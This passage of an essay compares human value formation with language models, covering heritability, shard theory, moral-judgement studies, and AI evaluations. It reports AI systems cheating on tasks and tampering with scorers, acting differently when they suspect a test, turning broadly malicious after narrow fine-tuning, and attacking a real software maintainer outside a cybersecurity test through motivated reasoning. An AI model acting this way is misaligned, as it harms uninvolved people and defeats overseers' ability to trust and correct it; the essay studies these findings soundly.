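Studies that include other relatives can test some of these assumptions. The Infinitesimal's *Twin heritability models can tell you whatever you want to hear* gives an example about IQ. Heritability was 0.56 when estimated from twins alone, but fell to 0.33 when researchers added adopted children, foster parents and spouses, and cultural transmission from parents to children accounted for another 0.27. Heritability estimates for values could fall in the same way. Kandler (2016) partly tested this by including the parents of 399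 twin pairs, and still found that genes were the main reason family members had similar values. Most of the variation in values came from experiences that family members did not share.

### Why heritability doesn't explain what people share

Heritability describes only differences between people, which is why having two legs has a heritability of about zero. If everyone in a town rates the importance of kindness between 7 and 10 out of 10, a heritability of 50% applies only to the differences within that range. It doesn't explain why nobody gives kindness a 2. The whole town may have inherited a capacity for sympathy, or every school there may teach kindness equally well.

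For the same reason, a small effect of the shared home doesn't mean that upbringing is unimportant. A study of German twins compares German homes with one another, so it can't detect the effect of anything all German children experience. A child raised with no care at all might end up with very different values, but twin samples rarely include such children.

Heritability also changes when people's circumstances change. If genetic differences and differences in experience each contribute 2 units of variance, heritability is 50%. If schools and homes then become more alike and experience contributes only 1 unit, heritability rises to 67%, even though nobody's genes have changed.

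### Miller's objection to shard theory

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued in 2022 that the heritability of values counts against shard theory. If everyone had the same simple reward circuits and learned their values from experience, differences in values would come from family, culture and media. But political values are about 40% heritable, and twin studies have also found genetic influences on moral, religious and economic attitudes. Miller also cites a review of 17,804 human traits in more than 14 million pairs of twins, in which the average heritability was 0.49 and the shared home usually had a negligible effect.

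Miller also points out that the heritability of intelligence rises from about 20% in infancy to about 80% in adulthood, and that the heritability of helpful behavior rises between the ages of 2 and 7. If genes had their effects mainly before birth and experience then took over, heritability should fall as children grow up. Genetic differences also affect the structure of the whole cortex, which shard theory describes as starting out mostly random.

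Alex Turner, one of shard theory's founders, had already answered a similar objection by comparing values to mathematical ability. Mathematical ability is heritable, but our ancestors had no use for algebra, so evolution can't have built it into the brain directly. Turner suggests that some people inherit better settings for learning, or slightly different initial wiring, in the parts of the brain that end up doing mathematics. Values could be heritable in the same way. For example, a child who finds other people's company more rewarding will spend more time with friends and may come to value loyalty more, without having a gene for loyalty.

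This is a good reply to the claim that heritable values must be inborn. It can also explain why heritability rises with age, because older children have more freedom to choose friends and activities that suit their temperament, and those choices then shape them further. But making this reply means conceding part of Miller's case. Shard theorists now need to explain which settings vary between people and how much they matter. Otherwise, their theory can fit almost any heritability that researchers find. The evidence on the cortex is also a problem for the claim that its initial wiring is mostly random, though genes can affect the size and connections of a brain region without specifying what it will learn.

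The dispute is less relevant to shared values than it first appears. Miller favours a richer set of inborn motives, but evidence that people differ for genetic reasons can't show that they have such motives in common. To find out where common values come from, researchers would have to change things that people normally share, such as their basic rewards or their contact with other people, and they can't ethically do this to children.

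## Experiments on AI systems

Researchers can run experiments on an AI system that would be unethical to run on a child. They can change its rewards, retrain a copy of it on different examples, or return it to the same situation a hundred times with one fact changed. They can also give it the questions that psychologists give people.

### Human-like verdicts

On familiar moral questions, language models answer much as people do. Danica Dillion's team reported in 2023 that ratings by GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, correlated at 0.95 with people's average ratings of 464 scenarios. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a research survey, describes a similar result for the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people from 230 countries decided whom a self-driving car should spare. Larger models have much the same preferences as the average participant. A system with no body or childhood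 can therefore reach ordinary human verdicts, though it may have learned them from the human writing it was trained on.

But the models express these preferences in an exaggerated form. Where people lean towards one option, a model tends to pick it almost every time. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) measures such differences by putting each dilemma to a model as many times as there are human answers to it. If *h* is the share of people who find the act acceptable, and *m* is the share of the model's answers that call it acceptable, the gap is

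|*h* − *m*|

The gap was wider for dilemmas that divided people. But a model that always gives the majority's answer would show the same pattern, with a gap of 0.05 on a dilemma that splits people 95 to 5 and 0.40 on one that splits them 60 to 40. This pattern could be mistaken for a divergence from human values on hard questions, even though the model agrees with most people on every dilemma.

A person who answered the same dilemma fifty times would probably give the same answer nearly every time too. In that respect, a model that never varies is more like one confident individual than something inhuman. The study also found that ten values made up 81.6% of the values that models mentioned but only 35.2% of those that people mentioned. This finding calls for the same caution, because few individuals draw on as many values as a crowd does.

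The average person is also an odd standard for judging whether a model's values are human. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) compares models with a representative sample of American adults. Most models gave more weight than the sample did to the moral foundations that liberals favour and less to those that conservatives favour, and more capable models differed more from the sample. Liberal Americans differ from the average in the same direction, so these models could still be well within the human range. The results are preliminary because the study used few questions and few answers from each model.

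Two minds can also reach the same verdict for different reasons, as Ruth and Omar did. In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026), people and five models judged whistleblowers in broadly similar ways, but the models described the whistleblowers' motives as more public-spirited and less hostile than people did. In four of the five models, attributing competitive motives to a whistleblower was also more weakly associated with the verdict on that person's character than it was in people.

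In a toll booth example from *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), someone's excuse for neglecting a duty involves a stolen car. People and models all reject the excuse, but most people call it irrelevant to the duty, while every model marks the case as morally wrong. These may not be their actual reasons, since both people and models can give a reason that played no part in their decision. Making the car borrowed instead of stolen could help distinguish the two reasons. The excuse would be just as irrelevant, but a person or model that had rejected it because of the theft would no longer have that reason to do so.

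Models also seem to respond to emotion differently from humans and from one another. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that positive emotions made most models judge actions more acceptable, and negative emotions made them judge actions less so. Only one human annotator showed this pattern. The others responded differently, perhaps because they took distress as a sign of extenuating circumstances. Among the models, negative emotions caused large shifts in over 20% of cases for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, while the judgments of GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Flash rarely shifted more than slightly.

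*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) suggests that models give more weight than people do to practical justifications and less to emotional cues. But the study had only 20 human participants, and the researchers told them to answer from immediate intuition. With time to think, they might have answered more like the models.

Researchers can test whether a difference in reasons matters by changing the cases and checking whether the agreement lasts. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) first confirmed that models matched human judgements on 30 scenarios, then reworded the scenarios to change their meaning. The correlation between human and model judgements fell. For example, people thought it much less moral to campaign for the release of rightfully convicted prisoners than of wrongfully convicted ones, while the models mostly rated the two campaigns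 as equally moral.

The study attributes these failures to the models' reliance on similar wording where people rely on similar meaning. The models tested are now more than a year old, and newer ones may do better. If the explanation is right, though, a system's moral judgements depend on which acts it treats as alike.

### Human-like representations

A representation is an internal state that stands for something, such as a pattern of activity in a brain or a long list of numbers in a language model. Researchers can't compare these two directly, so in 2008 the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and two colleagues proposed a method called representational similarity analysis. Researchers measure how similarly one mind represents each pair of items, do the same for the other mind, and then correlate the two sets of similarities.

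Take three acts and suppose that people and two AI systems rate the similarity of each pair from 0 to 1.

| Pair of acts | People | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a lost wallet and shoplifting | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Keeping a lost wallet and handing one in | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Shoplifting and handing in a lost wallet | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The correlation with people's ratings is 0.97 for System A. System B sorts acts by topic, and its correlation is −0.13. If a teacher tells System B that keeping a wallet is wrong, it will infer that handing one in is probably wrong too, and learn little about shoplifting. Real studies use many more items. There are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of *n* items, so 50 acts give 1,225 pairs.

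In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (2024), Andrea Wynn, Ilia Sucholutsky and Thomas Griffiths tested whether machines learn human values better when they judge similarity more as people do. Their learning programs repeatedly chose an act from a list and received a reward that reflected how people had rated it. Each program then adjusted the reward it predicted for similar acts. Programs whose similarity judgements were closer to people's did less harm while learning and generalised better. The result held for moral judgements and for ten aspects of human values, including honesty and fairness.

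One would expect this of any learner that generalises by similarity, so the experiment is weaker evidence about large language models, which bring a great deal of prior knowledge to anything new they learn. The values themselves came from the people who supplied the ratings. If Piet, who kept the wallet, had supplied the ratings, a program with human-like representations should have learned to be selfish just as efficiently. Two systems could have identical similarity ratings and opposite values, with each seeking what the other avoids, because representational similarity measures cognitive differences and can't detect purely motivational ones.

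Human-like representations may not be necessary for learning well, either. In *Alignment with Human Representations Supports Robust Few-Shot Learning*, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) analysed 491 computer vision models. Models whose representations were very similar to humans' or very different from them learned better from a few examples than those in between. But success in vision can be measured independently, because a picture of a cat shows a cat however the model represents it. With values, the aim is to match people's own judgements, so an unusual way of grouping acts seems more likely to cause mistakes.

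A system that tries to learn values by watching people faces a related problem. Suppose Ruth is a vegetarian and refuses a soup made with beef stock. A robot cook whose concept of meat covers only visible pieces may conclude that she dislikes soup. Sunayana Rane, Mark Ho and colleagues (2023) analysed this kind of error in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*. They showed that an observer who gets a person's concepts wrong can end up systematically wrong about that person's values, and proposed inferring both together:

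P(values, concepts | behavior) ∝ P(behavior | values, concepts) × P(values, concepts)

The left-hand side is how likely a combination of values and concepts is after observing the behavior, and ∝ means "is proportional to". Suppose the robot at first thinks it twice as likely that Ruth dislikes soup as that she avoids meat and counts stock as meat. Both explanations predict the refusal equally well, so it leaves the odds at 2 to 1. Then she eats a tomato soup made without stock, which has a probability of 0.1 on the first explanation and 0.9 on the second. The odds are now 4.5 to 1 in favour of the second. A robot that had never considered a different concept of meat could not make this correction. Rane and colleagues also found that people who watch someone act reason about that person's concepts.

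Newer work shows that human-like representations can emerge without anyone designing them. Changde Du and colleagues (2025) collected 4.7 million answers from language models asked to pick the odd one out of three objects, using 1,854 objects in all. The models' choices reflected 66 underlying dimensions, many of them easy for people to interpret and similar to those behind human choices. Lukas Muttenthaler's team (2025) trained vision models to reproduce human similarity judgements, and the models then generalised better to unfamiliar images.

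Florian Mahner and colleagues (2025) reached a less reassuring result with image-recognition networks, which relied more on visual properties and less on meaning than people did. The networks' agreement with human similarity judgements therefore partly concealed differences in how they and people sort objects. All three studies concern objects, and AI systems could share people's concepts of objects, such as dogs, without sharing their moral concepts, such as cruelty.

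### Emergent misalignment

The most direct way to test whether similar representations guarantee similar values is to change a copy of one system slightly and compare it with the original. Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues (2025) did this by accident, as they describe in *Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, meaning they continued its training on a small, specialised set of examples. In each of the 6,000 examples, an assistant answers a programming request with insecure code and doesn't mention the flaw.

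The new model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also gave malicious advice and argued that AI should enslave humans, although the examples contained nothing like this. It gave such answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of open-ended questions unrelated to programming, while the original model never did. The effect was weaker in most of the other models the team tested.

In one control experiment, the insecure code was the same, but the user asked for it for a computer security class. The model fine-tuned on these examples did not become broadly misaligned. Models apparently generalized from the implied intention behind the code, since its quality was the same in both sets. Monte MacDiarmid's team at Anthropic reported a similar result later in 2025 in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking*. Models that learned to cheat on programming tasks became deceptive in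 other ways, but much less so if their instructions had presented the cheating as acceptable. These results resemble the stories about Grace and the white powder, in which the meaning of the same spoonful depends on what she intended.

The change to the model can be tiny. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced the effect in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* with examples of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports. In one experiment they altered a single table of numbers in the model, and only by adding to it the product of two lists. If *W* is the original table and **u** and **v** are the lists, the new table is

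*W*′ = *W* + **uv**ᵀ

A table with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns contains 25 million numbers, and a whole model has billions, but **u** and **v** together contain only 10,000. The altered copy must therefore still contain nearly all of the original model's information about the world.

Miles Wang and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI suggest a mechanism in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They found a pattern of internal activity that was strongest when the model processed the words of morally dubious characters. Fine-tuning on bad advice increased this activity, and suppressing it reduced the misalignment. Retraining on a few hundred harmless examples restored normal behavior. On this account, the model had already learned from human writing how villains talk, and the fine-tuning made it more likely to talk that way.

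The original and the altered model therefore seem to have the same machinery with different settings, as Helen and Piet might. But the settings seem more tightly connected in these models than in people. A programmer who habitually hides flaws in code may become less honest in general, but probably won't come to favour human slavery.

Betley and colleagues mostly measured their model's written answers to questions, so the model may have been playing a role rather than pursuing a goal. This distinction matters less once a model can act, because a model that consistently plays a villain can do the same harm as one with a villain's goals. Later work found the effect with less contamination and in more realistic training. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports that contaminating 1–5% of the data was enough to make models dishonest in other domains. *OpenAI and Anthropic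 Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic published research in August 2026 in which models that had learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misconduct.

### Differences between current models

Commercial models are less alike than a model and its fine-tuned copy, but developers make all of them in much the same way. Their conduct still varies widely. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the safety testing company Gray Swan, measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. Cheating also includes tampering with the program that scores the work.

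| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The individual figures are imprecise. Faisal gives a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, so its rank among the better models is uncertain. But a margin of that size could not explain the difference between 0.8% and 62.8%, and Google's models alone vary nearly as much.

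Some of the variation may be cognitive. An agent that deletes another team's file may have failed to notice that anyone needed it, and a more capable agent may avoid cheating because it can do the task properly. Greater ability can also lead to more cheating, since finding a loophole takes skill. The rates show how differently similar products behave, but explaining the difference requires a closer look at individual cases.

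### Calling an act harmful and doing it anyway

One such case comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In July 2026 it gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that internet access was on and that the safeguards on Anthropic's general-release models were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations. In the most serious run, it attacked a real software project whose maintainer was not involved in the test. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

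During the attack, the model described the maintainer as a simulated character. If it believed this, its position was like Grace's when she believed the powder was sugar. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the episode in a simulation to test whether the mistake was honest. On long tasks, a model works from a written summary of its earlier steps. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to this summary, all suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. They then either let the model continue or asked it directly about the situation.

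After about four additions describing who would be hurt, the model answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and outside the task. Yet even with all 16, it still attacked in every run, so a lack of information can't explain what it did. When the researchers also added a section stating "DO NOT ATTACK", the model attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%, but this is still a large drop.

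Five of the six other models in this experiment, from Anthropic and OpenAI, also frequently attacked in circumstances where they called the attack harmful when asked. The sixth, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. The result depends somewhat on the question, since the researchers found a clear mismatch in just three models when they asked only whether the maintainer was real.

This looks like the gap that some researchers see in psychopathy between knowing that an act is wrong and being moved by that knowledge. In one way the evidence is better than any available for people, because AISI compared a model's answers with what the same model did in identical circumstances. Psychologists usually compare only what people say in answer to "Is it acceptable?" and "Would you?"

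But a psychopathic person who knows that an act is wrong still knows it while doing it. AISI obtained the judgement and the attack in separate runs, so the model may never have made the judgement in the run where it attacked. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs that ended in an attack contained any explicit reasoning about real harm. In the rest, the model was more like a person who would condemn a shortcut if asked, but is too absorbed in the job to consider it.

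Other AISI tests more closely resemble the human case. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions in cybersecurity challenges and then took those actions anyway during the same attempt.

The likeness does not extend to excuses either. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument about whether the maintainer was real, and Mythos 5 used them more than any other model tested. For instance, it treated a file meant for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, though many human programmers use such assistants. Every invalid argument the researchers found supported the conclusion that allowed the attack to continue, which they call motivated reasoning. Anthropic found similar bias in related incidents, along with a reckless willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

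People usually rationalize an act because they care, at least somewhat, whether it is wrong. Concluding the same about Mythos 5 would be rash, since a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its behavior. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded task completion too strongly, but acknowledge that their evidence for this is indirect. Their findings also come only from cybersecurity challenges, whereas clinicians diagnose psychopathy from conduct across much of a person's life.

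A second experiment tested eight models on 100 simulated challenges and measured how often each attempted to complete an attack on an outside target. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%, Claude Opus 5 in 1%, and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did. When Mythos 5 did not attempt to complete an attack, it usually cited a practical obstacle, whereas Mythos 5.1 more often reasoned that the attack would be harmful or outside its task.

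A drop from 60% to 0.3% between two versions of a model suggests a change of values, but the newer Anthropic models may instead have behaved well because they suspected that someone was watching. They considered that they might be in an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. People may also behave better when watched, for example by handing in a wallet in front of a security camera, but a psychologist can hide the camera. GPT-6 Astra's result is also uncertain, because it stated in 89% of its runs that the outputs of its software tools were fabricated and may have believed there was nobody to harm.

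### The proposal for "neurodivergent" AI

Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2025) argue in *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* that developers can never fully align an advanced AI system, and should instead cultivate many competing systems so that none can dominate. They call this "agentic neurodivergence" and define it as competing AIs with unrelated or partially overlapping goals. A journal version, *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, appeared in 2026.

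The name is misleading, because neurodivergent people don't necessarily have different goals from other people. Autistic and non-autistic adults, for example, score almost the same on care. In the lost wallet example, the proposal calls for more pairs like Helen and Piet rather than Ruth and Omar.

The argument that alignment is impossible starts from theorems about logic and computation. No general method can predict the behavior of every possible program, and Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues infer that nobody can fully control a sufficiently general AI. But the theorems don't rule out guarantees about a particular program, and engineers do prove things about programs they design for the purpose. A system can also behave unpredictably and still have good goals, just as a strong chess program predictably plays to win even though nobody can predict its every move.

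The safety argument is that many independent agents are unlikely to turn harmful at once. If each of *n* agents does so with probability *p*, the chance that all of them do is *pⁿ*. With five agents and a *p* of 0.1, this is one in 100,000. But the chance that at least one turns harmful is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

which is 41% for the same five agents, compared with 10% for a single one. Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on whether the other agents can stop the harmful one, and on whether they would want to, given that they have goals of their own.

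The assumption that the agents fail independently is also doubtful. If there is a 1% chance that all five share a flaw that makes them fail, the chance that they all fail together is at least 1%, a thousand times the original estimate, and adding more agents with the same flaw won't reduce it. Today's models have similar training data and methods. AISI found the same mismatch between answers and conduct in models from two competing companies, which is consistent with a shared flaw.

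Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues had models including ChatGPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, LLaMA and Grok debate questions such as how to end the exploitation of nature "even if it requires radical changes to human civilisation". A human and two small open models, Mistral-OpenOrca and TinyLlama, tried to change the other models' opinions with provocative arguments. The journal version reports that open models behaved more diversely, while safeguards made proprietary models harder to influence. The experiments don't test the main claim, because these older models were exchanging opinions and none had to restrain another that was doing real damage.

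Much of the proposal's expected benefit from diversity might not require conflicting goals. Agents that cared about the same things but reasoned differently could notice one another's mistakes, as a colleague who works through a problem on paper may catch an error that an intuitive thinker misses. Such agents would be neurodivergent in a sense closer to the human one, but developers would still have to give them good values.

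## Arguments for and against carrying the human findings over to AI

Autistic and non-autistic adults score almost the same on care, and on average good reasoners are just as averse to doing harm as poor ones. From findings like these, one could argue as follows:

1. Some people who think very differently from one another share many values.
2. So a difference in thinking doesn't by itself stop two minds from sharing values.
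3. AI systems think differently from people.
4. So this difference doesn't by itself stop AI systems from sharing human values.

The first premise has decent support, at least for differences in theory of mind. The step from 1 to 2 is weaker because it generalizes from the differences that exist among people to differences of any kind or size. The conclusion is also narrow because it removes only one possible obstacle to shared values. An AI system might still, for example, have no motive to care about anyone.

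*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* makes a more cautious argument that if people can act in ways that lead to a good future, then machines sufficiently like people probably can too. But Steven Byrnes has in mind a future AI that learns the way a brain does, so the argument has little bearing on machines that learn differently.

Both versions conclude only that AI systems could share human values, not that they will do so by default. One example is enough to show that something is possible, but what usually happens depends on the process involved. A human brain and a human childhood produce psychopathy in only a few percent of adults. Developers shape AI systems through whatever training they choose, and training on a few thousand examples of insecure code was enough to make one well-behaved model give malicious advice. The low rate of psychopathy in people is therefore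 a poor guide to what AI training will usually produce.

### Humans as evidence

The shard theorists Alex Turner and Quintin Pope think alignment researchers neglect their best source of evidence, human minds. Researchers often start from an abstract design, such as an ideal agent that maximizes a formula, and ask how to make it care about something in the real world. Nobody knows whether that problem has a neat solution, but some people do care about real things, such as dogs, diamonds and their neighbours, so some process must lead a learning system to care about them. Turner compares humans to billions of working computers, some of which have our values, left behind by aliens who solved alignment and then forgot how. He argues that a sensible engineer would start by finding out how those computers work.

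Turner proposes learning which rewards and experiences produce concern for others in people, then using that knowledge in a different kind of system. Turner explicitly doesn't argue that AI will turn out well because people often do. A common objection is that people care about one another because evolution favoured it, and AI will have no such history. Turner replies that evolution explains where the mechanism came from but not how it works, and that engineers built aeroplanes without evolving them. The reply is fair, but nobody yet understands the human mechanism well enough to build it, and existing proposals differ on how much of it is inborn.

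Pope also thinks human learning is much better evidence than evolution about how training shapes a system's goals. Pessimists often argue that evolution selected people for leaving descendants, yet people use contraception, so a process that optimizes for one thing can produce minds that want another. Pope thinks training an AI is much more like the learning in one person's lifetime than like evolution. There are also billions of people, each a separate trial of how rewards and experience turn into values, while humans evolved only once. Pope gives about 66% of the weight to human learning, 4% to evolution, and the rest to other evidence, including results from machine learning.

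But these billions of trials are not independent. If the results of any two trials have a correlation of ρ, then *n* trials are as informative about the average result as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For large *n* this is about 1/ρ. If people are a cluster within a wider class of learning systems, and their results have a correlation of 0.1 because of what they share, eight billion people are worth about ten independent trials. Nobody knows the real figure. Human data are excellent for finding out how differences between people affect their values, but much weaker on what learning systems in general come to value.

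One of Pope's examples is people who are blind from birth. They miss any inborn rewards that depend on sight, and their brains use the visual cortex for other things, yet they develop ordinary human values. A backup system for them probably never evolved, because blindness was such a severe disadvantage. Pope concludes that values can't be very sensitive to the details of the brain or its rewards. Blindness from birth is certainly a larger difference than a different thinking style. But blind children still hear voices, feel touch and depend on adults, so they have other ways to receive the same social rewards.

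Pope is also encouraged by how much people vary in their concern for others. Finding the most caring person in 1,000 takes only about ten bits of selection, where each bit halves the number of candidates. On a bell curve, that person would be about 3.2 standard deviations above the average. Pope reasons that if so little selection makes such a large difference, there should be room for minds that care even more. But even the kindest person has human reward circuits and limited power, so their example doesn't show whether such kindness would last in a far more capable mind.

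### Learning from human text

Like people, language models learn from human culture. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that a model first learns to imitate the many characters in its training text, and that further training then selects and refines one of them, the helpful assistant. They cite evidence that models use the same internal patterns for a trait such as sarcasm whether a person in a text or the assistant displays it. Assistants also make oddly human mistakes, as when a Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer it was wearing a navy blue blazer.

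The philosopher Joe Carlsmith draws a related contrast between AI training and evolution in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025). Natural selection couldn't have made our ancestors want genetic fitness as such, because they had no concept of it. But a language model has learned what honesty and harm are before developers begin to shape its conduct, and Carlsmith thinks this makes it more likely that these concepts will guide what it does.

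Learning from human examples is probably the best reason to expect today's language models to resemble us. But it implies that they are less different from people than we would expect from their machinery, so it doesn't show that very different minds can share values. It also gives us no reason to expect shared values in a system that learned mostly without human examples.

A shared culture may keep a model's values within the human range, but that range is wide and includes the values of villains. When researchers began a reply for Claude Opus 4 with words about hiding its secret goal, the model continued with a plan to make paperclips, a standard example in stories about dangerous AI. Marks and colleagues think it extremely unlikely that anything in the later training encouraged this goal.

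Later training could also weaken what a model inherits from human text. In the online discussion of *the persona selection model*, one reader predicts that large amounts of reinforcement learning will distort the assistant's character. Marks and colleagues leave open whether a model might have its own goals, separate from those of the character it plays.

### What all people have in common

If human studies find that thinking style has little effect on values, this may be because people's thinking doesn't vary enough (range restriction). Someone who tested water only between 20°C and 80°C would conclude that temperature has no effect on whether it is liquid. Similarly, systemizing may barely correlate with care among people, but the two could still be related in minds far outside the human range.

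A second problem is that people's values may have a common cause. Nearly everyone in the human studies has the same basic reward circuits, a body that can be hurt, and a childhood spent depending on adults. If these shared features produce human values, people who have them will agree even when they think differently, but an AI system without them might not. The human findings would then show little about minds that lack these features.

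Copying the reward circuits might not be enough. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* points out that human drives have always operated in human bodies and cultures, and at human speed. For example, people reliably feel sympathy for family members and not for bacteria, but they differ about flies. A machine with the same drive might feel no sympathy for people, or might care so much about teddy bears that it neglected people to look after them.

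People also have roughly similar power. One critic of Turner and Pope points out that humans treat much weaker beings, such as animals, rather badly. Supporters reply that vegans, pet owners and loving parents all care about beings who can't retaliate. The critic suggests that some concern for the weak comes from people's awareness that they could become weak themselves. A strong, healthy person may support rules that protect the weak because anyone can fall ill, and those rules also protect people who were never strong. An AI that never expected to be weak would lack this reason to support them.

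Parents are the best counterexample, since billions of them have almost complete power over a small child and most use it kindly. Parental care shows that concern can survive a large difference in power, but it probably depends on inborn drives, and a mind without them might not develop the same concern. As a political example, *Notes* mentions Lee Kuan Yew, who governed Singapore for about 30 years and, in Byrnes's view, stayed fairly sane and humble. But Lee's power was never absolute, and one leader is very little evidence.

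### A worked illustration

A simple formula shows how these objections affect the argument. Suppose that

value divergence = *a* × cognitive difference + *b* × motivational difference

with both differences in units of one standard deviation among people. The numbers in the table are invented, with *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.5.

| Pair | Cognitive difference | Motivational difference | Value divergence |
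|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth and Omar | 2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Helen and Piet | 0 | 2 | 1.0 |
| A person and an AI with human motives | 20 | 0 | 2.0 |
| A person and an AI with alien motives | 20 | 20 | 12.0 |

The AI with human motives differs from people twice as much as Piet differs from Helen, only because it thinks so differently from us. But a psychologist who studied just the two human pairs would say that cognitive differences hardly matter.

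The autism studies bear mainly on *a*, the divergence in values per unit of cognitive difference, because autistic people seem to differ from others more in theory of mind than in affective empathy. The true difference in care between the two groups is probably no more than about 0.25 standard deviations. If the groups are one unit apart in theory of mind, *a* is at most about 0.25 for care. That limit is fairly low for people, but it would allow an AI 20 units away to diverge by up to about 5 standard deviations.

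The psychopathy studies bear mainly on *b*, because reasoning is largely intact in psychopathy. Psychopathic traits correlate with care at −0.26, so each extra standard deviation of these traits goes with 0.26 standard deviations less care. This gives a rough value for *b*, though it is probably too high because the questionnaires overlap. Neither condition completely isolates one kind of difference.

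Both estimates also assume the relationship is linear. Suppose the cognitive part were instead 0.1*c* + 0.01*c*², where *c* is the cognitive difference. Ruth and Omar would then differ by 0.24 instead of 0.2, a change too small for most studies to detect, but the AI with human motives would differ from people by 6 instead of 2. The effect could equally level off at 0.3. There is mild evidence for this in people blind from birth, whose large cognitive difference seems to have little effect on their values.

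The effects of the two kinds of difference might also multiply rather than add. For example, a machine that can't recognise distress won't help anyone, however strong its sympathy. Language models resemble humans in vocabulary but run on very different hardware, so a single scale of cognitive difference is a simplification.

Experiments on AI can test minds outside the human range. In Andrea Wynn's experiment, programs that judged similarity less as people do caused more harm while learning, although all received rewards based on the same human ratings. This suggests that *a* isn't zero for simple learning programs, but the experiment didn't measure *a* for more capable systems.

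### When small differences become large

Even a small difference between an AI's values and ours could matter a great deal if the AI were very powerful. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that human value is fragile: a future shaped by almost the right values could be worthless. For example, an AI that shared all our values except our dislike of boredom might repeat a single pleasant experience forever.

Carlsmith applies Yudkowsky's reasoning about AI to people in *An Even Deeper Atheism* (2024). If slightly wrong values ruin the future when someone pursues them with unlimited power, and people's values differ slightly, then people should fear one another's unlimited power much as they fear an AI's. For example, some of Carlsmith's friends would accept endless repetition of the best experience, and by Yudkowsky's standard their values would ruin the future.

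Carlsmith cites the blogger Scott Alexander's explanation that differences in values rarely show because people built their moral systems to fit the same everyday cases. The systems therefore agree about theft and charity and disagree only in extreme cases. Classical utilitarians want more happiness and less suffering, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. Both would give an injured child a painkiller. With unlimited power, however, a classical utilitarian might fill the universe with bliss and a negative utilitarian might prefer it empty, even if they had the same thinking style and the same friends. Psychologists' evidence of shared values comes almost entirely from small-scale cases, so it can't rule out such differences.

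How dangerous small differences in values are depends on how they behave at the extremes. Suppose Ruth and Omar rate many possible futures, their ratings follow bell curves, and the two sets of ratings have a correlation of *r*. If Ruth picks her favorite future, Omar's expected gain is *r* times hers. With 1,000 futures and an *r* of 0.9, her pick is expected to be 3.2 standard deviations better than average by her ratings and 2.9 by his. Adding more futures to choose from raises the expected gain for both. The fragility argument therefore holds only if the correlation breaks down among the extreme options that only a very powerful agent can reach. Carlsmith notes that its defenders have to say much more about when and why this would happen.

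The researcher Katja Grace also doubts that a learning system would make the kind of mistake Yudkowsky describes. A face without a nose looks badly wrong, but image generators that learn from photographs almost never leave out the nose. Learned values might likewise be slightly off in many ways without missing a whole component.

Another possible reply is that people would agree if they reflected for long enough. Carlsmith calls this a convenient empirical hypothesis that nobody has properly defended. Psychological studies can't support it, since they mostly record people's first answers.

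One reader of the essay objects that the argument would also count against ordinary population growth. If adding powerful beings with different values always made us worse off, every birth would be bad for everyone else. But few people would be better off in a world of 800 million people than in one of 8 billion, because a larger population brings more invention and trade. Each person's share of the economy is a tenth as large in the more populous world, but if that economy is 20 times the size, the share is worth twice as much.

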